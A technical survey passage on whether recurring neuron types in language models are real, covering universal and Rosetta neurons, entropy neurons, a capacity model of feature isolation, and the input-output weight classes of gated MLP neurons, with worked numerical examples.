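If a type of neuron is more than a label, training should produce it again from different random starting weights. Several studies have therefore searched independently trained models for neurons that fire on the same inputs. Researchers can then separate recurring neurons from the rest without first choosing a property to look for, such as language.

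### Five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. They did the same for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. For each neuron in one copy, they searched each of the other four for the neuron with the most similar activations, measured by Pearson correlation over 100 million tokens.

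With 98,304 candidates, the best match may correlate fairly well even if no neuron truly corresponds. As a baseline, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces its neurons with random mixtures of them. The mixtures hold about the same information as the neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

e_i = average over m of [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_k ρ(i, k) ]

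where m runs over the other four copies, j over the neurons of copy m, and k over its random mixtures. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and its best mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. A high value means that the neuron itself recurs, and not only the information it carries.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) meet this threshold. The share is also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, although those two models have the same number of layers and neurons. Something other than size, such as the training data, must therefore affect the proportion of universal neurons.

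The share also depends heavily on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on five copies of GPT-2 small partway through training. After 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. Raising the cut-off by 0.1 roughly halves the share each time, so the group has no clear boundary.

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, which suggests that they matter, because training penalises large weights. They also fire less often. Before the activation function, most other neurons' values follow a bell curve, but those of universal neurons are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one rare feature.

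The method may explain part of this contrast. A neuron that mixes 20 features has a close counterpart only if a neuron in another copy mixes the same 20. The search will therefore mostly find neurons dominated by one feature, even if all the copies represent the same features in superposition.

### Do universal neurons persist and matter?

Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, 100,000 steps later. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lower around layers 3 to 5. Neurons in general may be less stable. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found that the neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B responding most to a given Python construct were still changing at the end of pretraining.

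Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. They report that removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. This is hard to believe, because it would mean GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons. Performance collapsed when Wild and Anderson switched off a random 30% of neurons. The comparison is weak evidence that universal neurons are especially important until someone repeats it with equal numbers of universal and other neurons from the same layer.

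### Families of neurons at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues read through many universal neurons, then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token is in capitals or contains a digit. For each test, they measured how much of a neuron's variance the answer explains. Most of the neurons they could classify fell into a few families:

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they are in the network |
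|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular part |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as medical text or places in Canada | No particular part reported |

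The unigram family includes neurons for single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron. Many families contain near-duplicates, such as the 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text.

They also found that each neuron's best match in the other copies tends to lie at a similar depth. This holds for neurons in general, so it is better evidence about layers than the families, which describe only about 1% of the model. Training from another random start distributes neurons in a similar way, so the differences between layers are not accidental. But the families that concentrate in certain layers are only mostly found there, which is compatible with a difference in degree, and syntax neurons show no concentration at all.

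### Roles defined by output weights

A neuron's output weights show approximately how it changes the score of each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied these weights by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn the final residual stream into token scores. They found three patterns:

- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others alone.
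- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set.
- A partition neuron raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

To find such neurons automatically, one can use excess kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values:

excess kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

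Here z is a token's value (in this case the cosine between the neuron's output weights and the token's unembedding vector), and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0. Suppose a neuron's values for 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, except that 50 tokens have a value of 10. Those 50 tokens are 0.1% of the vocabulary, but they raise the excess kurtosis to about 7.7.

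Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis and differ in the direction of their skew. Partition neurons are also coherent, but high kurtosis does not identify them. For example, a neuron that raised the logits of half the vocabulary by one unit and lowered the other half equally would have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network until close to the end, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. The researchers think these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, which would make the final prediction less overconfident.

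### Entropy neurons

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on token scores. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, the model's prediction became more spread out across tokens, but the correct token's rank barely changed. They call it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out a prediction is.

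The effect comes from the final LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose the part of the stream that determines the token scores has length 3, and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5, so after LayerNorm the part that determines the scores is 60% as long as it would be without the neuron. If two tokens had scores of 2 and 0, the scores become 1.2 and 0, and the probability of the first falls from 88% to 77%.

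*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this mechanism. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to almost zero, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. The researchers replaced neurons' activations with their averages, both with LayerNorm's scale free to change and with it held fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the replacement's effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it for some of them, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

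Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, and they describe the ones in Llama 2 as a distinct group. Of the roles researchers have defined by output weights, entropy neurons are the best candidate for a difference in kind, because they work by a different mechanism from ordinary prediction neurons. That mechanism depends on the network's final normalisation. The same study describes "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the model is uncertain.

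Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that make an attention head attend to the beginning-of-text marker. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, attending to this marker produces an output 19.4 times smaller than attending to an average token, so the neuron in effect switches the head off.

### Matching neurons between model families

In the largest study of recurring neurons, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models that differ in more than their random seed. They compared language models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and ran about 10 million tokens through each pair. Because different families split text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models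 share. They also matched image generators with other vision models of up to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated images.

Two neurons from different models match if each has a higher Pearson correlation with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model. If neuron A correlates most strongly with B, but B correlates more strongly with C, then A and B do not match. There is no minimum correlation, so even a weakly correlated pair counts if neither neuron has a better match. Dravid and colleagues call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons, a name from earlier work on vision models.

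This rule produced few matches in two control tests, although it would give about half the neurons a partner if all the correlations between two models of equal size were independent random numbers. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same inputs as the other's, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks also gave few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size in either test.

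In trained models, the number of Rosetta neurons R grows as a power of the total number of neurons N:

R = c N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons would grow about tenfold over that range, and their share would fall to about a fifth of its starting value. The curves fit closely (R² is about 0.99), but several have only three data points, and no language-model curve has more than six. The vision models gave a similar range of exponents.

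Two variations suggest that the result doesn't depend on the exact matching rule. When Dravid and colleagues loosened the rule to count two neurons as a match if each was among the other's k closest, they found more matches, but the exponents stayed below 1 and within a narrow range. When they required a neuron to match in more than two families, the number of matching neurons still grew more slowly than the total number of neurons.

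The vision model DINOv3 is an exception, as its matches do not grow steadily with scale. Its training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons. The scaling law therefore seems to depend on how a model is trained.

Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether universal neurons become rarer in larger models. By their definition, the number falls slightly, from about 1,530 in GPT-2 small to 1,253 in GPT-2 medium, while the share falls by more than two thirds. The share of Rosetta neurons also falls in larger models, but their number rises. The two studies differ on the number because Gurnee and colleagues require a fixed level of correlation, while a Rosetta neuron only has to be the best available match.

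### Recurring neurons grow more selective

Dravid and colleagues then compared the excess kurtosis of Rosetta neurons with that of other neurons. In Pythia, the Rosetta neurons' average rises with model size, while the others' average falls slightly and stays near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 show the same divergence, which they call the Neuron Polarization Effect. The matching rule doesn't guarantee this result, because they matched neurons by activation but scored them by output weights.

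Kurtosis is a reasonable but incomplete measure of whether a neuron is monosemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested it on neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. But a neuron can respond to one coherent thing and still affect many tokens, as a partition neuron does, and its kurtosis would not show that it is monosemantic.

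For vision models, Dravid and colleagues instead showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of Rosetta neurons, and a smaller share of other neurons, to be monosemantic in larger models. To check these judgments, the researchers had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Because it gives only yes-or-no answers, the experiment can show that the proportions diverge but not whether there is a gap between the groups.

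Rosetta neurons also become more specialised as models grow. For each one, the researchers took the 20 passages that activated it most and sorted them by type. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens, so a score of 1 for code means 12% of these passages are code. In Pythia, the scores for code and mathematics rise with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fall. All Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of data, so the shift is not due to a higher proportion of code in the larger models' training data. Random samples of other neurons showed no comparable shift.

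### Two neurons that detect JavaScript

Dravid and colleagues tested this selectivity in practice by using single neurons from Pythia-6.9B to find JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens. They averaged a neuron's activation over each function and kept the highest-scoring functions until they had about 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They then continued training GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) on these functions and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on new JavaScript.

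| Selection | F1 score for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript functions | 1.00 | 3.01 |

F1 combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of all the JavaScript that was selected. Here the two are nearly equal, so 98% of what the Rosetta neuron selected was JavaScript. The non-Rosetta neuron responded to web programming more broadly, including much PHP. Its selection was still useful, achieving about 60% of the possible improvement over random functions.

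The researchers chose both neurons before the test, based on their activations on other text. But the experiment compares only one neuron from each group. The Rosetta neuron was the strongest JavaScript candidate among all Rosetta neurons, while the other neuron had to come from its layer. The result shows how selective a Rosetta neuron can be, but it doesn't measure how much the two groups typically differ.

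### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain both the growth and the polarisation with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each helps to reduce the network's prediction error, and assume that importance falls as a power of rank:

w_r = C r^(−β), with β > 1

The isolation s_r of feature r describes the neuron that represents it most cleanly. It is the variance that the feature causes in that neuron divided by the variance from everything else. At s_r = 9, the feature accounts for 90% of the neuron's variance. The capacity model chooses the isolations that solve

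maximise Σ_r w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN and s_r ≥ 0

The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. If the feature has variance 1, the noise has variance 1/s, and both follow bell curves, the feature's remaining variance after the measurement is 1/(1 + s). Raising s from 0 to 1 halves this variance, but raising it from 9 to 10 reduces it only from 0.10 to 0.09. The budget κN reflects the assumption that the total variance of the activations grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

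At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth equally much for every feature that gets any. The derivative of w_r log(1 + s_r) must therefore equal the same constant λ:

w_r / (1 + s_r) = λ

Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Then λ = w_(r₀), and

s_r = w_r / w_(r₀) − 1 = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r ≤ r₀, and s_r = 0 beyond

We can find r₀ by treating rank as continuous and adding up the isolation from rank 1 to r₀. For β = 2, the sum is exactly (r₀ − 1)², so r₀ = 1 + √(κN). In general, r₀ grows roughly as N^(1/β).

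A feature counts as detectable in two models if its isolation is at least τ, which gives

number of detectable features = r₀ (1 + τ)^(−1/β)

With β = 2, r₀ = 100 and τ = 1.5, about 63 features are detectable. The budget is 99² = 9,801, or 9,801 neurons if κ = 1, so the detectable features take up 0.64% of them. With four times as many neurons, r₀ rises to 199, the number of detectable features doubles to about 126, and their share halves to 0.32%.

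| Rank of the feature | Isolation with 9,801 neurons | Isolation with 39,204 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 39,600 |
| 10 | 99 | 395 |
| 50 | 3.00 | 14.84 |
| 63 | 1.52 | 8.98 |
| 64 | 1.44 | 8.67 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.96 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 |

As a model grows, every feature that was already partly isolated becomes more isolated, and some less important features become partly isolated for the first time. This would explain why larger models have Rosetta neurons for specialised subjects such as code. The remaining features become less isolated on average, because their number grows at least as fast as the number of neurons.

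An exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a β of about 1.4 to 2. Dravid and colleagues assume that importance follows a power law but do not measure β in real data. The capacity model therefore explains why the number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly than the total but does not predict the exponent. They also simulated neurons with the predicted isolations built in, and their matching procedure recovered the right growth rates. This confirms that the procedure can detect such a pattern, but it does not show that real networks allocate their neurons this way.

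### One population or two?

In the capacity model, polarisation is a difference in degree. Isolation falls smoothly with rank, and in the smaller example only the choice of threshold τ separates a feature with isolation 1.52 from one with isolation 1.44. Isolation is exactly zero beyond r₀, but it approaches zero gradually, so there is no gap there either.

The example also shows that an average can mislead. When the number of neurons quadruples, the average isolation of the detectable features doubles from about 155 to 311, but the median stays at about 9. Each feature gets cleaner, but the median barely moves because newly detectable features enter at the bottom. The average rises because a few features at the top become extremely clean. Dravid and colleagues report only the average kurtosis of each group, so their results can't show whether a typical Rosetta neuron grows more selective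 or a few exceptional ones do, or whether the neurons form two clusters.

Part of the rise could also be a selection effect, since Rosetta neurons are a smaller share of larger models. Suppose that selectivity follows the same bell curve at every size and that Rosetta neurons are always the most selective ones. If they make up 5% of a small model's neurons and 1% of a large one's, their average selectivity is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in the small model and 2.67 in the large one. Selection can't be the whole explanation, however, because it would slightly raise the average of the remaining neurons, and in Pythia that average falls. Comparing the same top percentage of matches at every size would remove the effect.

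Depth could distort the averages too. Avrahamy and colleagues found that high kurtosis is concentrated in the middle and final layers, so a group with more neurons there would look more selective. Dravid and colleagues found Rosetta neurons at many depths, with no consistent distribution across model sizes. In Pythia-6.9B, these neurons are more concentrated in early layers, which should, if anything, lower their average kurtosis. But Dravid and colleagues did not compare Rosetta neurons with others from the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues made that comparison for universal neurons in smaller models and found that they have unusually high kurtosis for their layer, so depth alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

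The capacity model can also be tested by varying the correlation cut-off. If a feature has the same isolation s in two models, the capacity model predicts that its neurons will have a correlation of s/(1 + s), so an isolation threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. In the smaller example, about 77 features pass a correlation cut-off of 0.4, 71 pass 0.5 and 63 pass 0.6. This decline is gradual, as expected from a continuum, but it is much slower than in GPT-2 small. There, Nandan and colleagues saw the share of universal neurons fall by almost four fifths between cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6. They used excess correlation, which subtracts a baseline, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, a difference this large suggests that the capacity model is better at describing how the number of recurring neurons grows than how closely they match.

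## What neurons read from and write to the residual stream, layer by layer

Researchers can describe a neuron by the text that activates it or by the tokens that its output promotes. They can also compare its input weights with its output weights to see whether it strengthens the direction it detects, removes it or writes something unrelated. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, made this comparison for every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The calculation takes less than a minute per model and uses only the weights, so the results don't depend on a choice of text or on a learned dictionary.

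### Three weight vectors in each neuron

All 12 models have gated MLPs, so each neuron reads from the stream with both a gate vector g and an input vector u. Its output vector v sets the direction that it writes to. In the SwiGLU design, the neuron adds this to the stream:

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × v, where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the stream's vector after normalisation, and the number that multiplies v is the neuron's activation. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is still the most widely used gated design, found in models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. The Gemma models replace SiLU with GELU, a function of similar shape.

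A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the neuron can only add its output vector. A gated neuron can also subtract its output vector v, because u · x may be negative while the gate is open. Reversing the signs of both u and v doesn't change the neuron's behavior, because the two minus signs cancel. This reversal flips the sign of the cosine between g and v, so that sign has no meaning on its own, but the sign of the cosine between u and v is meaningful because it stays the same.

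### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by the cosine between u and v and by the absolute value of the cosine between g and v. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning one vector is within 60 degrees of the other or of its opposite. The table illustrates the six classes with made-up vectors of two numbers. The first number stands for "the text is French" and the second for "the text is a recipe".

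| Class | cos(u, v) | Size of cos(g, v) | Example g, u, v | Adds if x = (1, 1) | Adds if x = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) | (0.27, 0) |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) | (−0.73, 0) |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (−0.73, 0) | (−0.27, 0) |
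| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (−0.73, 0) | (0.73, 0) |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) | (−0.27, 0) |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0.73) | (0, 0.27) |

In a recipe, the conditional enrichment neuron strengthens a French signal, whether positive or negative, and the conditional depletion neuron pushes it towards zero. The proportional change neuron reads French through its gate and writes to the same direction, by an amount that depends on how strongly the text looks like a recipe. Only the orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that neither of its reading vectors detects.

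The last column also shows that the names don't always fit. When the French signal is −1, the enrichment neuron pushes it back towards zero, and the depletion neuron makes it more negative. This happens because SiLU(−1) is −0.27 instead of zero, so a slightly negative gate input reverses the neuron's effect.

Two random vectors would almost never have a cosine as high as the 0.5 cut-off. In OLMo-7B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016 in size. But the choice of cut-off affects how some neurons are classified. One OLMo-7B neuron that promotes the word "well" has a cosine of 0.60 between u and v and 0.41 between g and v, which makes it a conditional enrichment neuron. With a cut-off of 0.4 it would be an enrichment neuron, and with a cut-off just above 0.6 it would count as orthogonal output. Another neuron, which promotes "these", misses the depletion class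 by less than 0.001.

The "well" neuron also shows that the label "conditional" can mislead. Its gate and input vectors both detect that "well" is a likely next word, even though their cosine is only 0.48. This is possible because two vectors can both be similar to a third even if they are at right angles to each other. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze use the term "double checking" for two different vectors detecting the same concept. It makes the neuron more precise, because the activation is strongly positive only if both vectors detect the concept. Gate and input vectors are nearly at right angles in most neurons of all 12 models, and double checking may be one reason.

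### How the classes are distributed over the layers

In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, 25% of neurons write to a direction they read. The share rises to as much as half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In the late layers, relatively few neurons write to a direction they read, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

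OLMo-7B has a larger share of such neurons, 45%. The classes there are very unequal in size:

| Class | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

These classes overlap only loosely with the roles that Gurnee and colleagues defined by output weights. In OLMo-7B, for example, most prediction neurons have orthogonal output, and the only two entropy neurons are conditional depletion neurons in the last layer.

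Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers in all 12 models, but the details vary. In OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, conditional depletion neurons make up 17% of layer 9, shortly after the layers richest in conditional enrichment. The most abrupt change is in Yi-6B, where conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of layer 0, almost none of the next layers, and around 25% of each layer from 11 to 17.

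A cut-off can exaggerate such a drop, but probably can't explain all of it. If the cosines in each layer followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.55 would put 69% of neurons above the cut-off. The average would have to fall to 0.3 to leave only 2% above it. Yi's first layer is therefore a good candidate for a layer that differs sharply from its neighbours. Gerstner and Schütze note that the first layer also varies most from model to model.

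### One large cluster that moves with depth

The median cosine between u and v does not depend on the cut-off. In all 12 models it is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B it peaks in the early-middle layers, where conditional enrichment is most common. A negative median means more than half of a layer's neurons write at least slightly against their input direction, but few write strongly against it, since depletion neurons remain rare.

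Gerstner and Schütze also plotted every neuron as a point, with the cosine between g and v on the horizontal axis and the cosine between u and v on the vertical axis. Orthogonal output neurons do not form a cluster around the origin, as they would if they were a separate type. Many of them belong to clusters centred above or below the horizontal axis, so even these neurons tend to strengthen or weaken what they detect. There is no gap in the data between them and the conditional enrichment neurons, so the boundary comes from the cut-off.

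Most layers have one large cluster above the horizontal axis. It shifts gradually with depth and moves below the axis in the last few layers. Its cosines stay well below 1, consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the cosines in GPT-2 stay roughly between −0.8 and 0.8. These neurons therefore usually add something related to what they read, rather than an exact copy. For example, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

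In the last few layers (25 to 27 in Llama-3.2-3B), a new cluster appears close to the depletion class. Some models also have a separate cluster near conditional enrichment in their last layer, and the middle layers of OLMo have a second cluster below the axis, made up of conditional depletion neurons. The weights therefore contain evidence for both views, because the large cluster differs between layers in degree, while the smaller clusters look like groups of neurons that some layers have and others lack.

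Gerstner and Schütze identified these clusters by eye. A dip statistic, or a comparison with artificial clusters like the one Weis and colleagues made for brain cells, would show how separate the clusters are. The new cluster near depletion contains only a small minority of neurons. Even if it is a distinct type, most of the difference between early and late layers comes from the movement of the large cluster.

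### Is a change of sign a difference in kind?

A neuron with a positive cosine adds to the direction it reads, and one with a negative cosine subtracts from it. Adding and subtracting are opposite operations, which sounds like a difference in kind. But if u has length 1, a neuron with activation z changes the stream along u by

z ‖v‖ cos(u, v)

This amount shrinks to zero as the cosine approaches zero, then grows again with the opposite sign, so the operation reverses gradually. Neurons with cosines of 0.05 and −0.05 do almost the same thing, because nearly all of what they write is at right angles to u. Only neurons with cosines far from zero, such as 0.6 and −0.6, have clearly opposite effects.

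Whether two layers differ in degree or in kind depends on how much the neurons within each layer vary. Suppose the cosines follow bell curves with an average of 0.3 in an early layer and −0.1 in a late one. With a standard deviation of 0.3, 84% of the early neurons and 37% of the late ones have a positive cosine, meaning they strengthen what they read. The rest weaken it. Both layers contain both kinds of neuron in different proportions, so the layers differ in degree. With a standard deviation of 0.05, almost all the early neurons would strengthen what they read and 98% of the late ones would weaken it, so the layers would differ in kind, even if the median changed just as smoothly through the layers in between.

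The real models seem closer to the wide distributions. Gerstner and Schütze found many outliers in almost every layer, and OLMo's middle layers have clusters on both sides of zero. So for most neurons, the change of sign is best described as a difference in degree, although neurons at the two ends of the range do opposite things.

Counting neurons also doesn't fully measure how much a layer adds or removes. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded the activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B on more than 20 million tokens for *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons. They found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's input-output cosine and how often its gate is positive. Gates tend to be positive rarely in neurons that strengthen what they read and often in neurons that weaken it. A layer could therefore have a positive median cosine and still weaken more directions than it strengthens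 on a typical token.

### Older activation functions show a different order

GPT-2 and OPT do not fit the order from strengthening to weakening that Gerstner and Schütze found in all 12 gated models. GPT-2 has no gate and uses the GELU activation function. Gurnee and colleagues found its depletion-like neurons mostly in the earlier layers, whereas gated models have theirs mostly in later ones. The token detectors in the early layers of OPT, a ReLU model, also tend to remove what they detect. Researchers found these detectors by their activations, so they may not all be depletion neurons as the weights define them.

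GPT-2 and OPT are also older than the gated models and differ from them in training data and design, so this comparison can't show that the activation function is the cause. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on a recent collection of web text, with a position-encoding method common in current models. In versions with four to twelve layers, almost all neurons in the first half of the layers write against what they read. From around mid-depth, the share with a positive cosine rises to between a quarter and a half. The order seen in GPT-2 and OPT therefore also appears with newer training data, which makes the activation function a more plausible explanation, although the 2026 models are much smaller than most of the gated ones.

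Oh and colleagues also checked that the relation between input and output is not a matter of chance. They represented each MLP by a matrix J, which describes how a small change in the stream before the MLP changes what the MLP adds. Then they compared J with its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

C = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²

The numerator sums the products of matching entries in the two matrices, and the denominator sums the squares of J's entries. For a single neuron, C is the squared cosine between the direction it reads and the direction it writes, so C is high whether the two directions are aligned or opposed. As a baseline, the researchers randomly shuffled the output vectors among neurons in the same layer 999 times, which changes only how input and output vectors are paired. Every trained model had a higher C than any of its shuffled versions, whereas models with their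 random starting weights had a C within the range of their shuffled versions.

The sign of the relation also comes from training. In the 405-million-parameter models, half the neurons write opposite to what they read at the start of training, and 83% do so at the end. Among the most strongly coupled neurons, this sign appears within the first few percent of training, while the coupling is still a small fraction of its final strength. When Oh and colleagues trained small models on text whose tokens had been shuffled, the consistent opposition did not form. So the pattern depends on what the model learns from ordered text as well as on its design.

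### A gated neuron can act against its weights

Oh and colleagues measured both a neuron's weights and its behavior on real inputs. For the second measure, they found the direction in the residual stream to which the neuron's activation is most sensitive, averaged it over many tokens, and compared the average with the neuron's output vector. The two measures agree on the sign for 96% to 99% of neurons in their small and medium GELU models, but they can disagree in a gated model.

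For a conditional neuron whose gate vector is at right angles to its output vector, the second measure is approximately u · v times the average of SiLU(g · x). Suppose the cosine between u and v is positive, and g · x is −1 on 90% of tokens and 2 on the other 10%. SiLU is −0.27 in the first case and 1.76 in the second, so its average is −0.07. The neuron strongly strengthens its input direction on a few tokens but slightly weakens it on all the others, and the net effect is to weaken it on average. This matters because *GLUScope* reports that the neurons with the most positive cosines are also the ones whose gates are least often open.

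In OLMo-1B, one of Gerstner and Schütze's 12 models, the weights in the early layers suggest that neurons strengthen what they read, but Oh and colleagues' measure on real inputs does not. By that measure, the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer mostly oppose what they read until the last layer, where they strengthen it. This is nearly the reverse of the order that the median weights suggest. The two results do not contradict each other outright, since the measure covers only the 16 strongest neurons in each layer, while the median weights describe a typical neuron. But gated and ungated models may differ more in how their weights are arranged than in what their neurons do on average.

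A depletion neuron for the word "again" in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows the same problem. Gerstner and Schütze found that its activation is often negative, which happens only when its gate and input readings have opposite signs. This is unexpected because the gate and input vectors are similar once their signs have been made comparable, so their readings should usually have the same sign. Among the cases where both readings are negative, the activations are strongest where "again" is a likely next word, for example after "once". In these cases the neuron makes "again" more likely, the opposite of what we would expect from its class. These activations are small, so a search for the neuron's largest activations would have missed them.

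Small negative values like these can affect a model's performance. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied models with smooth activation functions and removed the negative inputs to those functions in a sparse group of neurons. This damaged the handling of syntax in particular. A control ablation that raised overall prediction error by the same amount did more damage on non-grammatical benchmarks. Classifying neurons by their weights alone can't show which ones rely on this effect.

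### What the classes do for the model

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the conditional enrichment neurons in early-middle layers add related information to concepts, while the depletion neurons near the end remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. This would match two of the four stages of inference that Lad and colleagues proposed. The examples in Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper can't test this idea, because the six neurons they examined most closely all come from the last four layers of OLMo-7B, and they selected those neurons for their clear effect on particular tokens. They also warn that similar weights do not always mean similar concepts, and they left ablations to future work.

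They and two co-authors followed up in September 2026 with *Weakening neurons*, whose full title attributes an "outsize influence" to these neurons. According to Oh and colleagues, the paper sorts the neurons of gated models into strengthening and weakening ones, and compares the cosine between each neuron's input and output vectors with the cosines of mismatched pairs. The mismatched pairs are a null baseline better suited to real weights than random directions are.

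In ungated models, interventions provide some evidence that the opposition affects predictions. When Oh and colleagues reversed the output vectors of the opposing neurons in their GELU models, the predictions shifted towards common tokens. Few neurons affect predictions directly, however. In about seven out of ten neurons of the 405-million-parameter models, the output opposes the direction that activated the neuron and is read by later layers, but hardly changes the next-token scores. Only one in twelve neurons moves those scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens, and five sixths of these are in the last quarter of the layers. This is again a strong concentration rather than a clean division between layers, because such neurons also occur earlier and the researchers chose the minimum effect.

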